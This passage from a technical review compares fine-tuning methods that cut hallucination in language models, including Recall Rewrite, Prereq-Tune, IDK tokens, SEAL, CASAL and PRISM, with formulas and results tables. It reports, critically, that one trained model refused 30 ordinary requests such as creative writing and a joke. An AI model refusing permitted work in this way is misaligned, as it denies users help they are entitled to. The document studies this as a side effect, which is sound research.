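In words, at least two of the five questions must produce an answer that states the claim, and no more than two may produce one that contradicts it. Requiring two questions guards against a question that gives away the answer. Allowing two contradictions makes room for vague questions that have several right answers. The results for Oldvik might be:

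| Claim | Questions with a matching answer | Questions with a contradicting answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a Norwegian violinist | 5 | 0 | Keep |
| She was born in 1987 | 1 | 5 | Remove |
| She studied in Vienna | 3 | 3 | Remove |
| She has recorded Grieg's violin sonatas | 2 | 2 | Keep |

A question can count in both columns because its two answers may differ. The claim about Vienna fails only because of the contradictions. The birth year fails both conditions, although SliCK, the test from the controlled experiments, would class it as at least weakly known because one answer was right.

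Finally, GPT-5 mini removes the failed claims with as few edits as possible, leaving "Maren Oldvik is a Norwegian violinist. She has recorded Grieg's violin sonatas. Her recordings are a lovely place to start." If too little had survived, the target would have been "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information." The base model then trains on the rewritten answers with the ordinary loss.

On the real data, the method removed 8,199 of 39,853 claims that required knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. Some of the removed claims were true. One was that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, but all ten times the base model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy.

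The test also makes mistakes. One claim stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, and the questions asked for both the city and the year. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but the claim failed because the model named a wrong city in response to three questions. About 19% of the removed claims had no contradicting answers, so the base model may have known some of them.

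### Fewer biographies, and better ones

The table shows the results for 500 biographies. The unsupported counts are calculations from the published figures, to the nearest hundred.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
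| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

UNIT's result is the easiest to interpret because it eliminated about 2,900 unsupported claims with almost no loss of supported ones and no extra refusals. Recall Rewrite eliminated about 7,000 but also lost half of the supported claims. UNIT is better if a false claim does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a true one does good, and Recall Rewrite is better above that threshold.

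Recall Rewrite's refusals inflate both its FActScore and its supported share, so it is fairer to compare the Recall Rewrite model with the ordinary model on the 248 people both wrote about. The ordinary model averaged 14.7 supported and 15.6 unsupported claims per biography, a supported share of 48.5%. The Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 supported and 8.0 unsupported claims, a share of 56.3%. About 12 points of the overall 20-point rise in supported share therefore came from declining to write about harder cases, and about 8 from writing more accurately about the same people.

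By the same figures, refusing removed about 5,100 unsupported claims and 1,400 supported ones, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. Writing shorter biographies removed about another 1,900 unsupported claims and 1,100 supported ones, a ratio of only 1.7 to 1. The model was therefore better at choosing which people to decline to write about than at choosing which details to leave out.

It declined to describe 248 people whom the ordinary model described, and the ordinary model had been mostly right about only one of them, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The others included Maja Jager, a Danish archer whom the ordinary model had described as a Swedish singer who competed at Eurovision.

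Refusing mattered less on WildHallucinations, whose subjects are generally better known. The Recall Rewrite model declined 55 of 500 subjects, and its supported share was 84.2%, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary model. On the 444 subjects that both described, the share rose from 79% to 84%, so most of the gain came from more accurate answers. But the Recall Rewrite model also declined eight subjects that the ordinary model had described well. One was the blood-thinning drug Lovenox, about which the ordinary model had made 21 claims, all of them right.

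### Known claims and refusal examples

Because the methods differ in several ways, Becker and colleagues also ran a test that varied only the share of known claims among the facts in the training answers. Each version had the same 1,777 questions with answers and the same 302 with refusals. The results on biographies were:

| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported |
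|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other answers contained no unknown claims refused often. Refusal examples evidently have little effect if the other examples train the model to state things it doesn't know. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that randomly assigned "I don't know" answers don't teach a model when to abstain.

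The 50% and 0% versions had almost the same supported share, so the effect was not gradual. The test also had no version between 50% and 100%, the range that matters most in practice because about 79% of the knowledge claims in the original answers were already known. The training answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the 100% version and 12.6 in the 0% version.

The number of refusal examples also matters. In a test of different thresholds, Becker and colleagues kept Recall Rewrite's usual filter but cut the refusals in the training data from 302 to 100. Refusals on biographies fell from 252 to 66, and the supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's 45.1%. UNIT also produced far more supported claims (5,043 against 2,989). On biographies, Recall Rewrite's lead over UNIT therefore depends heavily on its refusal examples, and asking questions was not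 clearly better than UNIT's simpler probability test. A stricter filter, which required at least three questions to produce two matching answers each, raised the share to 49.8% with about the same number of refusals.

Many of the 302 refusals were mistakes. In seven cases, GPT-5 mini returned a refusal even though it had removed no claims. One of these questions was a logic puzzle that asked whether someone who has eaten no food today has eaten any pizzas, given that all pizzas are food. In 114 cases, the model had removed at most a quarter of the knowledge claims, and more than half of those answers contained code.

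The trained model learned the habit of refusing. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 requests, mostly for creative writing, including one for a joke about a man who works at the US tax agency. These refusals account for its entire drop in score on that test. Its average across four tests of general ability was 68.9, compared with 69.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. An easy improvement would be to allow refusals only when a claim has been removed.

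### A second model and the cost

Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 3 7B and found a smaller effect. The share of biography claims that were supported rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, but refusals rose from 3 to 120 and the number of supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730.

OLMo's developers have released a version of the model from each stage of its training, which allows a rough comparison between Recall Rewrite and a full training recipe. On biographies, the official model after preference training and RL had a supported share of 51.8% and made 4,860 supported claims. It beat Recall Rewrite on both measures, though it refused 229 times. On WildHallucinations, Recall Rewrite had the higher supported share, 82.7% to 78.5%. The official model was trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the later stages. Becker and colleagues did not test whether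 those stages would add to Recall Rewrite's gains.

Preparing the data for Qwen cost $43.98 in GPT-5 mini fees, or about 1.3 cents per example. At that rate, a million examples would cost about $12,700, plus computing for the base model's answers. Two-thirds of the fees went to splitting answers into claims and writing questions. Developers could reuse those claims and questions with another base model, but they would have to repeat the remaining steps because knowledge differs between models. Becker and colleagues consider the method more useful for diagnosis than for preparing large training sets, partly because good questions are harder to write for answers that combine many facts and reasoning steps.

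### Teaching the facts first

Prereq-Tune, Liu and colleagues' method, keeps the unknown facts in the training answers but teaches them to the model beforehand. It uses two sets of LoRA add-on weights. The first learns the facts and the second learns the task:

$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{know}}} L(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}};\, D_{\text{know}})$$

$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{skill}}} L(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}};\, D_{\text{task}})$$

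Here $\theta_0$ are the base model's weights, $D_{\text{know}}$ is a set of paraphrased facts and $D_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training data. The developers first train the knowledge add-on on the fact that John Estes was born in 1987. They then freeze it and train the skill add-on to write his biography. Because the year is already in the weights, this training rewards the model for retrieving it instead of guessing. After training, they discard the knowledge add-on and use $\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$.

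This works only if the skill carries over from facts in the add-on to facts in the base model. To encourage that, Liu and colleagues trained on invented people and gave each one several knowledge add-ons. One might contain only a person's birth year and another only the birthplace, and the same skill add-on was trained to produce a matching biography for each. In a test with new invented people, they gave two knowledge add-ons conflicting facts, such as Mira Telka being an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. The model's answers matched whichever add-on was in place about 95% of the time.

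In biographies of real people, Prereq-Tune raised Llama 3 8B's share of correct claims from 32.7% to 45.3%, while the number of claims per biography fell from 20.8 to 16.0. Each biography therefore had roughly seven correct claims both before and after, while incorrect ones fell from about 14 to 9. Training on the same invented people without the first stage gave only 15.4%, so separating facts from skills was essential. The gains were smaller on medical topics (4.4 points) and short questions (1.5 points). Becker and colleagues did not include Prereq-Tune in their comparison, so its results can't be ranked directly against Recall Rewrite's.

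Liu and colleagues also taught the model to abstain by leaving some invented facts out of the knowledge add-on and changing the matching answers to "I don't know". This worked only slightly better than the R-Tuning variant, which relabels real questions. The model still declined to answer 33.6% of the questions it knew, compared with 35.5% for the R-Tuning variant.

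## Trials that change the training loss, down to single tokens

Developers can also leave the training answers unchanged and adjust how much the model learns from each part, such as the year in a violinist's biography. They still need a way to find the tokens that state facts and to decide how far to trust each one.

### Origins in summaries and dialogue

Summarisation researchers adopted such losses early, because human-written summaries often contain facts missing from the article. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, checked 300 news headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts absent from the text they summarised. One headline gave Thursday as the release day of a Microsoft upgrade, but the text named no day, and a model can match headlines like this only by learning to make up days.

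The headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Kang and Hashimoto's method, loss truncation, uses this difference. It trains the model on all the data for a while, then keeps track of recent losses and skips the examples with the highest ones. The resulting headlines were rated as factually accurate as human-written ones. However, the method throws away a whole example because of one bad word and can also discard accurate headlines with unusual wording.

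Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, removed only the unsupported words from the training loss. They trained a classifier on 2,000 summaries in which people had marked such words, ran it on the summarization model's training data, and set the mask $m_t$ in the SFT formula to 0 for every word it flagged. On 50 test articles, raters judged the new model's summaries factual 46.5% of the time, compared with 39.1% for loss truncation and 37.4% for ordinary training. The mask helped even though, in a test against human labels, about 38% of the words the classifier flagged had support in the article.

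Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Dialogs via Focus Learning*, used graded weights for chatbots that answer from a supplied passage. They measured the similarity $r_t$ between each token of the reply and the passage, and turned it into a weight:

$$w_t = 1 - \ln(1 - r_t + 0.01)$$

A token with a similarity of 0.9 gets a weight of 3.2, and one with no similarity gets about 1. The weight multiplies the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, which generally raises the loss on passage-related tokens that the model gets wrong. On FaithDial, a set of conversations based on Wikipedia, an automatic measure of consistency with the passage rose from 79.5 to 82.6.

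All three methods are meant for text that has a source document. Closed-book answers need another signal.

### Softer targets from a larger model

Ordinary SFT pushes the probability of each target token towards 1, even where several words would fit. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, added a term like the one in self-distillation, but with a larger model as the teacher:

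$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} - \alpha \sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log q_t(v)$$

As before, $p_t(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $q_t(v)$ is the student's. If the teacher gives the target token a probability of $p$, the loss is lowest when the student gives it $(1+\alpha p)/(1+\alpha)$. For example, if the target token is "1987" and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.05, the student's best probability is 0.525 when $\alpha$ is 1 and about 0.14 when $\alpha$ is 10.

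This softens the target only if the teacher is unsure. A larger model is more likely to know the violinist, and a teacher probability of 0.95 would give the student a target of 0.975 whether or not the student knows her. The method could therefore teach a small model to guess, as Schulman predicted for models that imitate ChatGPT. Self-distillation to reduce forgetting avoids this problem because its teacher is an earlier copy of the student.

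Nguyen and colleagues trained three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters on Dolly, a set of general instructions, and then had them summarise news articles. On XSUM, the best distilled versions scored higher than ordinary SFT for consistency with the article, as measured by Vectara's classifier: 76.2 against 73.8 for Llama 2, 80.9 against 79.2 for Llama 3.1, and 77.6 against 76.0 for Qwen 2.5. On CNN/Daily Mail, the gains were 1.4, 0.3 and 0.2 points. Another measure, based on the model's attention to the article, fell for Llama 2 on both datasets at the same setting. The Llama 2 student also trained on text written by its teacher, so softer targets were not the only change.

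In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, two models were asked to summarise a report that the rugby player Josh Strauss was joining Sale Sharks. The ordinary model described the club's history, stadium and trophies. The distilled model kept to the story but added that the contract was for two years, which the article text did not mention. They treat this as a minor refinement, but it is a hallucination by the standard for summaries. They did not test closed-book answers.

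### A new token for missing knowledge

A model can take the signal from its own mistakes instead of a teacher. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added an IDK ("I don't know") token to the vocabulary. Whenever the model fails to rank the actual next token first, the loss moves part of the target to the IDK token:

$$L_{\text{IDK}} = -\sum_t \left[(1-\lambda_t)\log P(x_t) + \lambda_t \log P(\text{IDK})\right]$$

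$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{P(x_t)}{\max_v P(v)}\right)$$

Each probability is conditional on the preceding text. Suppose the text gives the year as 1987, but the model assigns that year a probability of 0.1 and its top prediction, 1990, a probability of 0.4. Then $\lambda$ is 0.375, so the target puts 62.5% on "1987" and 37.5% on the IDK token. Because of the factor of one half, the target never gives the IDK token more probability than the right token. If the model ranks the right token first, $\lambda$ is zero, and an extra term, $-\log(1-P(\text{IDK}))$, penalises any probability on the IDK token.

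The new loss needs no labels, so Cohen and colleagues could use ordinary text to pre-train Mistral 7B, an open model, on a further billion tokens. They compared the result with semantic entropy, a method that needs no extra training. It samples several answers, groups those with similar meanings and declines to answer unless one group contains more than half of the samples. The percentages below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

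| | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Declined | PopQA: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 48.0 | 0 | 35.5 | 64.5 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 52.5 | 24.1 | 23.4 | 20.4 | 9.3 | 70.3 |
| IDK token | 52.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

On TriviaQA, the IDK token removed more than half of the wrong answers without reducing the number of right ones. On PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and works, the model lost 15 of its 35.5 points of correct answers, although Cohen and colleagues describe the overall loss of knowledge as small. Semantic entropy achieved most of the benefit without training, but it has to generate several answers to every question. Further training on the same text with the ordinary loss barely changed the scores, so the gains did not come from new facts in the text.

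The weight $\lambda$ can understate uncertainty because it depends on how far the correct token's probability falls below the highest, not on how widely the model spreads its probability. If the model spreads its probability evenly over eighty years, the correct year, 1987, ties for first place and $\lambda$ is zero, even though the model's output favours no year over another. An exact tie is unlikely, but $\lambda$ is also small whenever the correct token's probability is close to the highest.

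The new loss can also destabilise training. Without the cap and the extra term, models learned to predict the IDK token nearly everywhere. Even with both, training failed for the two smallest models, which have 70 and 160 million parameters. At one point the larger of the two predicted no tokens correctly. Cohen and colleagues attribute the failures to the new token's initial probability, which was so small that the computer rounded it to zero.

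Long answers are a more serious problem for practical use. The loss applies to every token, but many mispredictions in ordinary prose concern wording rather than knowledge. If a model predicts "large" where the text has "big", the loss treats the mismatch as a gap in knowledge. When Cohen and colleagues tested summarisation, they had to suppress the IDK token because it was likely to appear somewhere in any long text. With it suppressed, scores for overlap with reference summaries fell by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. They suggest restricting the loss to tokens such as names.

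### SEAL: using the signal without refusing

*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies almost the same loss in supervised fine-tuning. Its method, SEAL, calls the extra token REJ, for "reject". The token's probability serves as a warning while the model searches for an answer, but the model never writes the token in the answer itself.

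The search keeps the eight most promising partial answers at each step, a technique known as beam search, and ranks them by:

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{1}{1 - P_t(\text{REJ})}$$

Here $y$ is a candidate answer to question $x$ and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. A REJ probability of 0.5 at one token of a five-token answer lowers the score by 0.69/5, or about 0.14. That could be enough to change the choice between two birth years that are almost equally likely.

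Huang and colleagues trained separate models on 10,000 short questions and 2,000 long ones, all built from Wikipedia. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA | Biographies (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.0 | 37.3 | 33.2 | 9.2 | 33.1 |
| Ordinary SFT | 64.1 | 35.7 | 32.3 | 8.7 | 25.0 |
| SEAL's loss only | 65.6 | 36.9 | 36.3 | 9.4 | 27.4 |
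| SEAL's loss and search | 66.5 | 39.5 | 39.0 | 9.5 | 29.8 |

The model does not use the token to refuse, so its gains on short questions come from more correct answers. SEAL differs in this way from most methods that make a model more cautious. On biographies, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score by eight points, and SEAL recovered about five of them. SEAL also raised the average number of correct claims per biography from 13.9 to 17.7, though the base model averaged 29.3.

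The new loss accounts for slightly more than half of the average gain on short questions. The rest comes from the beam search, but the other methods chose the most probable token at each step, so some of that gain may come from searching more widely rather than from the REJ penalty. For Mistral Nemo 12B, the new loss alone gave slightly lower accuracy on TriviaQA than ordinary SFT.

The probability of the REJ token is related to what the model knows. In a test on 500 PopQA questions, the token had a probability below 0.1 for 75% of the known questions and was among the three most likely tokens for 78% of the unknown ones. Huang and colleagues therefore tried letting the model write the token. If it appears partway through a sentence such as "The lyrics were written by...", the system discards the sentence and writes a refusal instead. In their comparison, this method led to more refusals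 on unknown questions and more correct answers on known ones than R-Tuning did.

### Weighting whole examples

A paper from April 2026, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), objects to making the decision token by token. Its method, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, gives each training example a single weight. The base model answers the question five times, each time after seeing three different solved examples, and a judge model compares the answers with the reference. If $s$ of the five are right, the example's weight in the loss is:

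$$w = \frac{s + 1}{6}$$

An example that the model always answers correctly has a weight of 1, and one that it never answers correctly has a weight of 1/6. For examples it never answers correctly, the target also includes an "I don't know" token after the reference answer. A trained model might therefore reply "Glasgow, Scotland" and then add the token. A developer can show that answer with a warning or hide it.

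Treating a marked answer as an abstention makes the method comparable with others. For 100 questions from HaluEval, a general question set, the published rates for Llama 3.2 3B imply:

| | Right, unmarked | Wrong, unmarked | Marked or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 31 | 69 | 0 |
| SEAL (token written out) | 28 | 47 | 25 |
| Knowledge-weighted | 26 | 31 | 43 |
| R-Tuning | 15 | 7 | 78 |

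*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* ranks knowledge weighting far above R-Tuning on its own combined metric. AA-Omniscience's net score would reverse that order, giving about 8 to R-Tuning and −4 to knowledge weighting, because a model this small gets most questions wrong and scores higher by declining them. Knowledge weighting comes first only if the penalty for a wrong answer is between about 0.1 and 0.5 times the credit for a right one.

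The comparison with SEAL also depends on the scoring. The paper reports 29.8% accuracy for its own method and 27.9% for SEAL, but its own figure includes right answers marked with the warning token, and SEAL's can't include any. Without those marked answers, SEAL gives slightly more right answers. Its weakness on these questions is that it leaves about 16 more wrong answers unmarked.

The weights themselves were useful. When all examples had equal weight and the "I don't know" tokens were kept, the model marked 22% of its right answers on HaluEval as doubtful, compared with 11% under the weighted loss. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the figures were 42% and 22%. With the weights but no "I don't know" tokens, average accuracy was 39.2%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary SFT.

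The method transferred less well to questions unlike its training data. On RefuNQ, the model marked 67% of the unanswerable questions, but also 47% of the answerable ones. Many of the marks on answerable questions may be justified, since the model may not know the answers. But on SelfAware it marked 42% of the answerable questions and only 16% of the unanswerable ones, which that can't explain. The model had apparently learned to recognise obscure facts rather than unanswerable questions.

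### CASAL: training the activations

The remaining short-answer method uses no target tokens. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), at Meta, build on the finding that a model's activations differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Earlier researchers had used this difference for "steering", adding a fixed vector to the activations every time the model runs. Their method, CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning), trains the effect of steering into the weights, so nothing has to be added when the model runs.

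The model first answers each question ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. The researchers then record the activations in one layer at the last token of each question, and average them over the known questions ($\bar a_k$) and the unknown ones ($\bar a_u$). For an unknown question with activation $a$, the training target is:

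$$t = a + \alpha(\bar a_u - \bar a_k)$$

For a known question, the sign of the difference is reversed. Training then adjusts that one layer to minimise the squared distance between its activations and these targets.

Suppose that, along one axis, known questions average −1 and unknown questions average +1. With $\alpha = 2$, an unknown question at 0.8 gets a target of 4.8, and a known one at −0.7 gets a target of −4.7. The two groups move apart, which makes it easier for the later layers to treat them differently. CASAL never trains the model on example refusals, so it relies on the model's existing tendency to decline when its activations point in the "unknown" direction. The model already declined some unknown questions before training.

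Yang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA questions based on Wikipedia and tested on others based on web pages. They compared CASAL with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a common form of RL.

| | Unknown questions answered wrongly | Known questions declined | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% |
| SFT | 35.4% | 15.1% | 90.3% |
| DPO | 33.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| GRPO | 33.1% | 18.1% | 87.3% |
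| CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% |

CASAL was about as good as the others at preventing wrong answers to unknown questions, and it declined fewer known ones. The drop in accuracy on known questions is worrying because the model seems to have made more mistakes on facts it knew, not just declined more of them. Accuracy apparently covers only the questions that the model attempted, since the last two columns add up to more than 100% before training. Accuracy fell by a similar amount on PopQA, from 91.1% to 84.3%, while wrong answers to unknown questions fell from 74.4% to 23.4%.

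CASAL's clearest advantage is that it needs less data and computation. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800, and it used less than a thirtieth of the computation per token that LoRA training needed. Yang and colleagues also report that a model trained on TriviaQA answered 11.7% of unknown EntityQA questions wrongly, down from 50.7%. The size of that drop is uncertain because the starting figures given for EntityQA match those for TriviaQA's web questions, and another part of the paper gives different ones.

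The results also leave out borderline questions, where a model most needs good judgement about whether to answer. CASAL assigns a question to neither group if four, five or six of the ten answers are right.

### How PRISM marks facts and risk

In April 2026, Tencent researchers Xu, Zheng and Song published *PRISM*, which applies an extra penalty only to tokens that state facts. They began with requests from real users and answers from DeepSeek-V3. An automated pipeline extracted 3.3 million facts from 265,568 answers, or about twelve per answer. It also recorded 867,000 links in which one fact relies on an earlier fact or on the user's request.

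The pipeline gives every token a fact mask, which is 1 if the token belongs to a factual claim and 0 otherwise. It also gives each sentence a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1, where a higher score means weaker support. A sentence that depends on a doubtful claim is doubtful too, so it takes on the highest risk among itself and the sentences it relies on directly:

$$\tilde r_j = \max\left(r_j,\; \max_{j' \to j} r_{j'}\right)$$

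The support weight of each token in the sentence is then $w = 1 - \tilde r_j$.

Suppose one sentence in an answer says the violinist was born in 1987 (risk 0.4) and a second says she was 20 when she made her first recording (risk 0.1). The age depends on the birth year, so the second sentence's risk rises to 0.4 and its support weight falls to 0.6. The formula uses the earlier sentence's original score, so risk passes along only one link. A third sentence that relies only on the second inherits 0.1 instead of 0.4.

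These scores measure how well supported the text is, not whether the base model knows the fact. Two "gates" account for the model's own knowledge by checking its current probabilities.

### The two gates and the complement loss

The first gate is open only if the model already ranks the target token, or label, above every other token. The second gate tests what would happen if training moved some of the label's probability elsewhere. It multiplies the label's probability $p$ by the support weight $w$, shares the freed probability among the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, and checks whether the label would still be first. If $q$ is the probability of the strongest rival, the gate is open when:

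$$p\,w \;\ge\; q\cdot\frac{1 - p\,w}{1 - p}$$

With a support weight of 0.6, two tokens with different probabilities give opposite results:

| | Confident prediction | Close contest |
|---|---|---|
| Label's probability, $p$ | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Rival's probability, $q$ | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Label after the shift, $pw$ | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Factor for all other tokens | 0.52/0.20 = 2.6 | 0.70/0.50 = 1.4 |
| Rival after the shift | 0.13 | 0.56 |
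| Second gate | Open | Closed |

In the confident case, the label remains much more likely than the other year after the penalty, but in the close case the penalty would make the other year more likely, so PRISM doesn't apply it. Xu and colleagues included this gate because the penalty might otherwise teach the model a different answer, and nothing suggests that the other year is any more accurate.

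If both gates are open and the token is part of a fact, its penalty weight $a_t$ is $1 - w$, which is 0.4 in the confident case. Otherwise $a_t$ is zero. The penalty, which the paper calls a complement loss, grows as the label's probability approaches 1:

$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N_{\text{fact}}}\sum_t a_t \log(1 - p_t)$$

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{comp}}$$

Here $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of fact tokens, $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the average loss per reply token, and the chosen value of $\lambda$ is 0.1.

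The ordinary loss still applies to every token, so PRISM limits the model's confidence without stopping it from learning the fact. If nearly all the reply's tokens belong to facts, the loss and the penalty for a token with $a_t = 0.4$ balance when the label's probability is about 0.96. If only a quarter do, each fact token has a larger share of the penalty, and the two balance at about 0.86. Under ordinary SFT, the best probability would be 1.

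The gates also leave some risky facts without any penalty. If the model doesn't know the violinist, 1987 will usually not be its first choice, so the first gate stays closed while SFT teaches it the year. The penalty can begin only once the model prefers 1987. Because of the second gate, PRISM penalises moderately doubtful claims but not the most doubtful ones. In the confident example, this gate closes once the support weight drops below 0.25. With no support at all it is always closed, because the label's probability is multiplied by zero and any rival then has a higher probability.

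### PRISM's results

Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary SFT, SEAL and NOVA, which filters out unfamiliar examples. In each pair of figures, the first is the average of three factual tests and the second is the average of four tests covering knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0 / 75.4 | 73.0 / 73.9 | 71.5 / 47.3 |
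| SEAL | 73.0 / 76.1 | 75.0 / 77.2 | 71.4 / 47.0 |
| NOVA | 74.4 / 74.1 | 74.9 / 77.8 | 67.2 / 49.1 |
| PRISM | 74.5 / 77.1 | 75.7 / 77.8 | 72.9 / 48.0 |

PRISM had the best factual average on all three models, but none of the three tests is closed-book. HHEM checks whether a supplied text supports the output. PopQA and TriviaQA are usually closed-book, but Xu and colleagues gave the model five retrieved passages with each question. The results show that PRISM can help a model answer from documents, but not that it reduces false statements made from memory, the problem the training method is meant to address. The results also don't include refusals.

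The gain was only half a point on Qwen3 4B, where accuracy on TriviaQA did not improve. On Qwen3 8B it was 2.8 points, mostly because accuracy on PopQA rose from 54.9% to 60.8%.

PRISM's improvement in general ability on Qwen3 8B comes almost entirely from IFEval, which tests instruction following. It scored 61.9 there, compared with 45.7 for ordinary SFT. SEAL and NOVA both scored 61.0, so the SFT run was probably unusually poor on that test. Without IFEval, the average is 83.3 for SFT and 83.1 for PRISM. On Llama 3.1 8B, PRISM gained on mathematics and programming but lost about three points each on general knowledge and IFEval.

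Tests of the individual parts, all on Qwen3 4B, weakly support the design. Without the model-aware reallocation, the factual average was 73.8, slightly below ordinary SFT. Without the fact mask, the factual average was 74.3, but the general average fell from 77.1 to 73.0, again mostly because of IFEval. This suggests that penalising confidence on tokens that don't state facts interferes with other skills.

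With $\lambda$ at 0.1, PRISM beat SFT on both averages. At 0.01, where the penalty is almost negligible, it did worse than SFT on both, and IFEval fell by seven points. Such a weak penalty is unlikely to have done that much harm. Some of the differences are probably noise between training runs, so a half-point gain on the same model is not good evidence of an improvement. Xu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a trade-off between factual correction and general ability.

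### Annotation and side effects

The methods differ most in what a developer has to prepare.

| Method | Where the loss changes | Preparation | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softer targets | Every reply token | A larger teacher model | Little change on four reasoning and comprehension tests |
| IDK token | Every token | No labels, but a billion tokens of further training | Summaries slightly worse, with the token suppressed |
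| SEAL | Every reply token | No labels; beam search in use | Instruction-following scores up by less than a point |
| Knowledge weighting | Whole examples | Five answers per question, a reference and a judge | No broad test |
| CASAL | One layer's activations | Ten answers per question and a reference | Within half a point on knowledge, mathematics and science |
| PRISM | Tokens that state facts | About 3.1 million annotated spans | Average up, mainly through IFEval |

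PRISM's annotations take by far the most work to produce, but another model can reuse them because they describe the text rather than the model. Knowledge weighting and CASAL require new sampling for each base model. SEAL needs neither such annotations nor sampling, and it raised accuracy on short closed-book questions, so it is the natural method to try first for those questions.

A method can also change a model without lowering its benchmark scores. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's token probabilities from those of its base model. The average divergence was 4.01 for SEAL, 3.91 for ordinary SFT and 3.69 for knowledge weighting. The differences are small, but they fit the methods' designs. SEAL gives probability to a token that the base model never used, while knowledge weighting reduces the influence of unfamiliar examples.

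### Whether a token is the right unit for a fact

Tokens are a convenient unit because the loss already has a term for each one, but a fact can span more than one token. The name "Michio Sugeno" takes several, and once a model has written "Michio", it may predict the rest easily, whether or not Sugeno is the right person. The uncertainty is mostly at the start of the name, so a method that scores each token separately may miss an error in the rest.

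Tokens also mix facts with phrasing, and the IDK token and SEAL can't separate the two. PRISM's fact mask addresses this but requires annotation. UNIT's test of the model's likely alternatives separates them with less effort, and a loss could use it too.

A model that refuses at a particular token has to decide before it has finished the answer, and the tests of knowledge weighting suggest that deciding afterwards works better. When the "I don't know" token came before the answer in the training data, the model marked 27% of its right answers on HaluEval as doubtful, compared with 11% when the token came after.

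However, judging whole examples is too coarse for long answers, because they often mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. Huang and colleagues compared SEAL with a filter that kept only examples about well-known subjects. On LongFact, a test of long answers, the filter lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 64.5 to 63.1, while SEAL raised it to 67.2. The filter relied on Wikipedia page views to estimate what the model knew, so poor estimates may explain part of the drop.

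It is better to decide what to trust claim by claim, even if the loss then acts on each claim's tokens. PRISM comes close but scores risk by the sentence, as Mask-DPO does in preference training. If a sentence gives the violinist's well-documented birthplace and a doubtful birth year, PRISM assigns both the same support weight.

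## Trials of factual preference training

Unlike token-level losses, preference training can teach a model from its own mistakes. This works only if the preferences favor the more accurate response, and ordinary preferences often don't.

### Longer answers and more false claims

Lin and colleagues measured the problem while developing FLAME. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers, had it write several new answers to each of a large set of instructions, and used the same model to rate how well each answer followed the instruction. Training on the resulting preference pairs made the model more helpful, with a judge model preferring its new answers to its old ones 72.9% of the time. It also made biographies 22% longer, adding an average of 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones to each. Only 30% of the added claims were true, compared with 44% of the claims in biographies written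 before this training. On two other sets of factual questions, false claims also increased, although true ones increased faster.

The ratings in that experiment came from a model, but human preferences can have a similar effect. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) tested three models that summarise Reddit posts. After RL on human preferences, all three scored lower on AlignScore, an automatic measure of consistency with the source. The score fell by 11.8 points for BART, an older summarisation model, and by 1.2 for Llama 3.2 3B.

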